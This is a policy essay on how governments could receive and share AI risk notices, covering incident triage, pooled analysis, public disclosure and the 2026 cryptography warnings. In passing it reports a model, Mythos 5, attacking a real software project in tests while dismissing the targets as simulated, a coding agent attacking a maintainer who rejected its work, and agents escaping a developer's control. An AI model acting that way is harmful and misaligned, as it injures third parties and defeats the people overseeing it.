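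Bad behaviour in a test is better evidence than good behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to replay an episode from July, when Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during AISI's tests. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model believed that nothing was real.

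A notice before release should therefore report how often the model suspected it was being tested and whether the testers tried to measure the effect of that suspicion. An expert learns very little from being told only that a model "passed". After an incident, the logs of what the model did outside the laboratory are more useful than new tests, so an institute with limited time should ask for them first.

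### Sorting incidents by international importance

A recipient of incident notices must also decide which of them need a response from other countries. Gomez and colleagues designed a test for this, with eight steps:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude this kind of case, such as military use?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? Any of these calls for immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm.
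4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic (level 4 or 5)?
6. Does containing it require several countries? A country's lack of expertise or information can be a reason to answer yes.
7. Could permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

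The answers lead to one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means governments should coordinate a response. "Alert" means they should share information or help a country that lacks capacity. "Discard" means no international response is needed.

Gomez and colleagues applied the test to ten incidents. Besides the state-backed cyber-espionage, they escalated large numbers of sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, an influence campaign by Russian military intelligence, and a network of websites that planted Russian disinformation in the data used to train chatbots. They treated two incidents as alerts, an exposed database at the AI-agent platform Moltbook and a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

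They discarded three cases. Nobody had confirmed that AI played any part in the alleged ricin plot. The Israeli army's reported use of AI to choose targets fell under the military exclusion. In the third, OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting, but its AI had not contributed to the attack.

#### Harms that accumulate

At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 of the deepfakes an hour. Each image might rate only level 2 or 3, so an official who assessed them one at a time would never escalate any. Assessing chatbot users individually would also fail, because it is nearly impossible to establish whether a particular conversation caused a person's illness. Yet OpenAI estimated that around 500,000 people a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Grouping the individual cases in step 4 caught both problems.

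The severity scores are less certain than the result. Gomez and colleagues report that grouping put both cases over the threshold at step 5, but that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored level 3 in several categories, and the test has no rule for combining categories, so another team could reasonably have sent them as alerts.

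Continuous harm creates a further difficulty. If chatbots are affecting people in every country all the time, the answer to the questions about cross-border harm is always yes, so they don't help decide when to raise an alarm. Gomez and colleagues suggest following the example of banks, which expect a certain amount of fraud and investigate when losses exceed it. Developers would report a sudden rise in the rate of harm, but they would first have to agree on what to count, since each company now uses its own categories.

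#### Near misses

Security researchers got into the Moltbook database in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm rated only level 2 or 3, but criminals who found the database first could have caused a level 4 or 5 disaster, a risk the test identified only at step 8.

Near misses are easy to overlook because there may be no victim to complain. Often only the developer knows about them, and it has the least reason to report them. Even perfect reporting by developers would have missed some of the ten cases, because intelligence analysts, journalists and media researchers uncovered the Russian campaigns from outside.

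#### What a paper exercise can show

An exercise like this can reveal where a rule leads to an odd result or depends on a definition that nobody has written. It is weak evidence of whether a duty officer with conflicting reports in the middle of the night would reach the same answer. Gomez and colleagues both designed the test and applied it to ten cases about which much was already public. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge some steps differently, and they recommend exercises with outside participants. Ten selected cases also cannot show how many false alarms the test would raise among thousands of ordinary reports.

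The Hugging Face break-in, which came after the paper's April 2026 cut-off, is a useful extra case. OpenAI's agents had escaped its control, so step 3 would have called for escalation without any need to measure the damage. But no government could have answered step 3 until OpenAI identified the agents as its own.

### Pooled analysis

Governments without an institute could pool their analysis by sharing a team of experts, who would read notices, question the developer and explain to each government what it needed to do. If 20 countries each paid $250,000 a year, they would have $5 million, enough for a small team that none of them could justify alone.

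Parts of this already exist. UK AISI's work includes informing allied governments about new capabilities and risks. It says that it agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with the Australian institute, and that Britain and Germany issued a joint statement in June on managing the risks of advanced AI. But these arrangements are among rich countries, and Bolivia would need a service it had a right to use.

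A single team could pass its mistakes on to every member or come under pressure from its host government. Two teams in different countries would reduce both problems, provided that members were told when the teams disagreed. The June ban is harder to guard against, since it would have stopped either team from testing Mythos 5 unless that team was American and on the approved list. Both teams would need the standing licence at least as much as the national institutes do.

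### Plain instructions

The alternative is to rely on the short warnings proposed earlier for all states. Their instructions can be understood without expert help, and the warnings work even when the state of origin has cut off everyone's access to the model.

The drawback is that the recipient has to take the instruction on trust. How much this matters depends on what the instruction costs. A ministry should act when

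p × L > c

where p is the probability that the warning is right, L is the loss that acting would prevent, and c is the cost of acting. Suppose an attack would cost a hospital $10 million. If installing an update costs $10,000 and would prevent the attack, it is worth doing even if the chance that the warning is right is only slightly above 0.1 per cent, so the ministry has no need of an expert. If the only protection is to take the hospital's network offline for a week, at a cost of $4 million, the chance has to exceed 40 per cent. The ministry then needs someone who can tell it whether the evidence is that good.

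Plain instructions are enough for cheap precautions and should go out first. Expensive precautions need analysis by a pooled team, which can follow within hours if the team already has its licence and a contact at the company. Until the team has seen the evidence, the sender should label each instruction as unconfirmed, as a relay agency would.

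## Telling governments or telling the public

A sender could avoid most questions about whom to tell by publishing its warning. Public disclosure needs no confidentiality agreement and reaches all states at the same time, but nobody is required to read it or act on it. Notifying a government puts the warning in front of an official who can ask questions and may later have to explain a failure to respond. It can also start a formal process. Under the draft articles on cross-border harm, the notified state has up to six months to reply and can ask for consultations. A company's blog post does not start that process, even if government officials read it.

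### Draft article 13

The International Law Commission's draft articles require states to inform the public as well as other governments. Under draft article 13, the "States concerned", that is, the state of origin and the states likely to be affected, must give the public likely to be affected relevant information about the activity, the risk and the harm that might result. They must also find out what those people think. Each government chooses suitable means, and the article 14 exception for security and industrial secrets applies too.

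Asking for views is useful only while a government can still change its decision, so this duty fits prior notification better than incident notification. In the invented case, the affected public is almost everyone who might need a hospital, and State A could not hold hearings for all of them. It could instead publish a short description of the planned model and accept comments for a month from groups such as hospital associations, at home and abroad. State A would consider the comments but could proceed despite objections.

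Article 13 also leaves both governments in charge of what people hear, so it is little help where they would rather keep quiet.

### What companies could share before training

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Commitment I commits them to assessing the risks of their models, including before and during training "as appropriate". Commitment VII commits them to publishing how they are carrying out the other commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share any details they withhold from the public with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments".

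The word "including" means the promise could cover foreign governments, but a company can keep it without telling any of them more than it tells the public.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, works out what the commitments could mean before a training run begins. The paper lists eight kinds of information:

| Information | Use to a government | Public, or trusted actors only? |
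|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Testers and cybersecurity agencies can plan their work | To be weighed: the dates hint at when the model will be released |
| Computing power | Shows whether the run will cross a legal threshold | To be weighed: it hints at costs and performance |
| Training data | Biological data, for example, may point to biological abilities | To be weighed: companies guard their data |
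| Expected abilities and risks | Public services can prepare | To be weighed: competitors could use the forecast |
| Monitoring during training | Shows whether the company is watching for surprises | Public, if it exposes no security weakness |
| Location, owner, energy source and size of the computing cluster | Reveals training runs in the government's own territory | To be weighed; full details for trusted actors only if publishing them would invite attack |
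| Security measures | Shows how well the company protects the weights | Public statement that security is adequate; details for trusted actors |
| Testers, their resources and their time | Shows how thorough the testing will be | Public |

Belfield argues that collecting all this would add little burden for companies, because they need it to plan the run anyway. The first four items can also be checked against one another. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships between the computing power used to train a model, the amount of data and the model's resulting ability, so a company that reported an enormous run and a modest forecast would face questions.

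Those four items are also the ones companies most want to keep from competitors, and Belfield does not settle whether to publish them. A home government could make the comparison in private and publish only whether the figures were consistent. Secrecy about location is harder to justify because, as Belfield points out, the largest clusters are increasingly obvious, and satellite images can show their power plants.

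In the invented case, State A is the company's home government and State B hosts the computers. Belfield does not discuss such a split, but one of the paper's aims is to assure governments that nobody is conducting secret training runs in their jurisdictions. That aim is a good reason to treat State B as a trusted actor, at least for the details of the cluster and its security.

Companies have carried out the public half of commitment VII mainly by publishing safety frameworks and, when they release a model, reports on how they tested it. They have carried out the confidential half mostly by giving early access to the US government and a few outside testers, such as Britain's AISI. Much of this happens after training, when it is too late for the preparation Belfield had in mind. A US executive order that required developers to report planned training runs was still in force when Belfield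 wrote, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU still requires developers to notify the Commission, and California now requires large developers to publish their frameworks. No company appears to publish all eight items before it starts a training run.

### The cryptography warnings of 2026

In late 2026, two companies followed the pattern of commitment VII on a much larger scale. They gave their own government the details but told the public only a few sentences. The disclosures concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online payments and private messages secure.

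*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began privately telling the National Security Agency (NSA) and the American AI safety institute that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal it.

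Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI later confirmed part of this account. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They notified the government before releasing the models, although the notice concerned what the models had found rather than the models themselves.

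On 30 November Anthropic published a different result, a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind the new "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic had first shown it to a group of outside cryptographers and the US government, as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). Outside experts found the attack interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. Unfortunately, the government's warning about the other weaknesses came two days later, and many readers confused the two.

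On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies supported faster adoption and that the NSA did not specify which systems were affected.

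Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called for urgent action on the same day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that the agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026). Whitehouse said the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use, but declined to name them. The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reports that the prime minister's office also agreed with the American assessment. The speed of the NCSC's statement suggests that the agency had heard beforehand, but it could have known for months or only for hours.

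No public record shows when any other government learned of the weaknesses. Close US allies may have heard through the same channels as Britain. Most other governments probably first learned of them from the American press release. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that by 4 December the chief executive of Cloudflare, an American internet company, had posted that his firm had been briefed. At least one American business therefore apparently knew more than most governments, even though their countries' banks and ministries rely on the same cryptography.

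In their joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. But they announced they would move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

### Guesswork and falling prices

Experts tried to deduce what the agencies had left out. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods of protecting web traffic, were both affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves from the methods that the NSA had told operators to remove. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve was "broken", a word that cryptographers use more loosely than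 the public does. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

None of this confirms which algorithm is weak. But Valsorda worked from protective advice, and attackers could do the same with a short warning to all states.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared after the warning. A US official said that people did not need to hoard food. The warning was probably not the only cause of the price moves. In the same week, Anthropic published a separate paper and rumours spread that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with consequences for encryption. Still, information that can move prices this much is valuable to anyone who receives it early, so a confidentiality agreement for AI notices should also ban recipients from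 trading on them.

Soghoian mainly worries that frightened organisations will replace their encryption in a hurry, which costs more than a planned change and can take down important systems. NIST, the civilian standards agency, did little to help them plan. In its one statement, late on 3 December, it named no algorithms and did not appear to address the private findings.

The missing detail matters more to some readers than to others. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get the improvement without doing anything. Those people do not need to know which algorithm is weak, but a Bolivian bank with old software written in-house does, because it has to decide what to replace first.

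### Governments that keep a warning to themselves

The two governments known to have received confidential warnings both have agencies that break codes as well as protect them. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the NSA does both jobs itself. Such an agency has a reason to repair a weakness at home but leave it unrepaired abroad. Publication removes that option, because foreign targets can then protect themselves too.

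Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and had kept them secret in order to exploit them. There is no public evidence that it had. In 2014 Bloomberg made a similar claim about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a popular encryption library. Citing anonymous sources, it reported that the NSA had known about the flaw for at least two years and had used it. The NSA denied this. The US government has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to reveal flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics itself. Soghoian wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in such decisions.

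Delay can do harm even before anyone can use the weakness. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Better encryption protects future messages, but not those already copied. If a foreign ministry could have replaced its encryption in September but first heard of the problem in December, three months of its messages may be permanently exposed.

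Outsiders cannot judge whether the US government delayed the warning longer than necessary, because the companies withheld the dates. The secret lasted for months, but VandeHei reports that the NSA went public sooner than even the companies had expected, even though this alerted its own intelligence targets.

Private notice can also hide what a government does in response. According to VandeHei, the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and the NSA's scrutiny goes further than the public knew. Officials may have had good reasons each time, but without publication, voters and other governments can't tell whether they did.

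### What early detail gives attackers

Publishing the attack itself would have been reckless, because replacing cryptography around the world takes years, and until then anyone with the method could try to use it. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to manage this and described the threat as one for national security. The remaining threat is hostile states, which have the most patience and the largest stores of intercepted messages.

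Secrecy only delays the spread of discoveries, however. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, argued in Fortune on 4 December for careful disclosure but against slowing research. She thinks nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have an obvious interest in continuing the research, cited the essay in support of their own position. But their experience supports her argument, since they separately found weaknesses within a few months. They have not disclosed whether they found the same weakness.

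A simple calculation shows how quickly the value of secrecy can decline. Suppose that each month there is a probability r that a hostile group finds the weakness for itself. The chance that it has done so after t months is:

1 − (1 − r)^t

If r is 5 per cent, an invented figure, the chance is about 14 per cent after three months and 46 per cent after a year. Keeping the details secret is worthwhile only if defenders use that time, and most of them cannot if they do not know there is a problem. A bare announcement may also raise r, because rival laboratories would learn from it that there is something to find. Any announcement should therefore include instructions that let defenders start at once.

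### Whether a deadline could work

People who find flaws in ordinary software have long used a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the software's maker privately, then publishes the details after a fixed period. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for such flaws, gives the maker 90 days. If the maker produces a fix in that time, the team normally waits 30 days after the fix so that users can install it. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the team gives the maker seven days instead of 90. The CERT Coordination Center, an American clearing-house for such reports, normally allows 45 days.

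The deadline works because the finder controls publication. A maker that ignores the private notice knows its customers will hear about the flaw anyway. In the cryptography case, by contrast, the companies consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and neither faced a public deadline.

Software flaws also usually have a maker who can fix them. AI notices vary much more, so a single 90-day limit would not suit them all:

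- **A flaw in a particular product.** If a model finds one, the ordinary rules of coordinated disclosure can apply.
- **A weakness in widely used mathematics.** No single company can repair it. An executive order of June 2026 gave US agencies until 2030 to protect their most important systems against the decryption of data, and until 2035 to finish the whole move. Details should stay secret until the most critical systems have changed over, with a final date that officials cannot keep postponing.
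- **A planned model.** The release date is the natural deadline for a summary of the tests. If the company cancels the release, its government should still publish a summary within a year or so, because another developer may build something similar.
- **An incident.** The public should get a short account within days of the company stopping the agent, and the technical explanation after the victims have closed the holes it used.
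- **Help with weapons of mass destruction.** Working instructions should never become public. The fact that a model can provide them, and what the company has done about it, can.

Details of a problem can have one deadline for publication, with a much earlier deadline for revealing that the problem exists. Since 2025, Project Zero has announced that it has found a flaw within about a week of reporting it to the maker. The announcement names the maker, the product and the date when Project Zero's deadline expires, but does not describe the flaw.

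Suppose that the AI companies told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses on 1 August 2026, a date invented for the example. A strict 90-day rule would have forced them to publish the attack on 30 October, while most of the world was still exposed. A rule requiring them only to disclose within a week that the problem existed, and to advise people to change over, would have brought the public warning forward by almost four months. It would also have given rival laboratories their clue that much earlier. The earlier warning is probably worth that risk for encrypted messages that others are already storing, but it might not be for a weakness that criminals could find and use within days.

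An intelligence agency should not be able to extend a deadline alone, since it may benefit from the delay. An independent panel with security clearances could hear the agency's reasons, decide whether to grant the extension, and publish any new date, even if it had to keep the reasons secret.

On the day a company notifies a government, it could also publish a digital fingerprint of the notice, like the one suggested for files in reading rooms. Once the full notice was released, anyone could check it against the fingerprint to confirm what the government had been told and when.

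The United States may be moving in the other direction. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reported that the NSA was considering sweeping limits on AI companies' cryptography research. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) says the rules could require security clearances and give the agency a first look at findings. It also cites a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused this work. The agency could have a first look and companies could still publish after a deadline, since coordinated disclosure also begins with private notice. But a power to forbid publication indefinitely would override any deadline, so companies would need a law that lets them publish once it passes.
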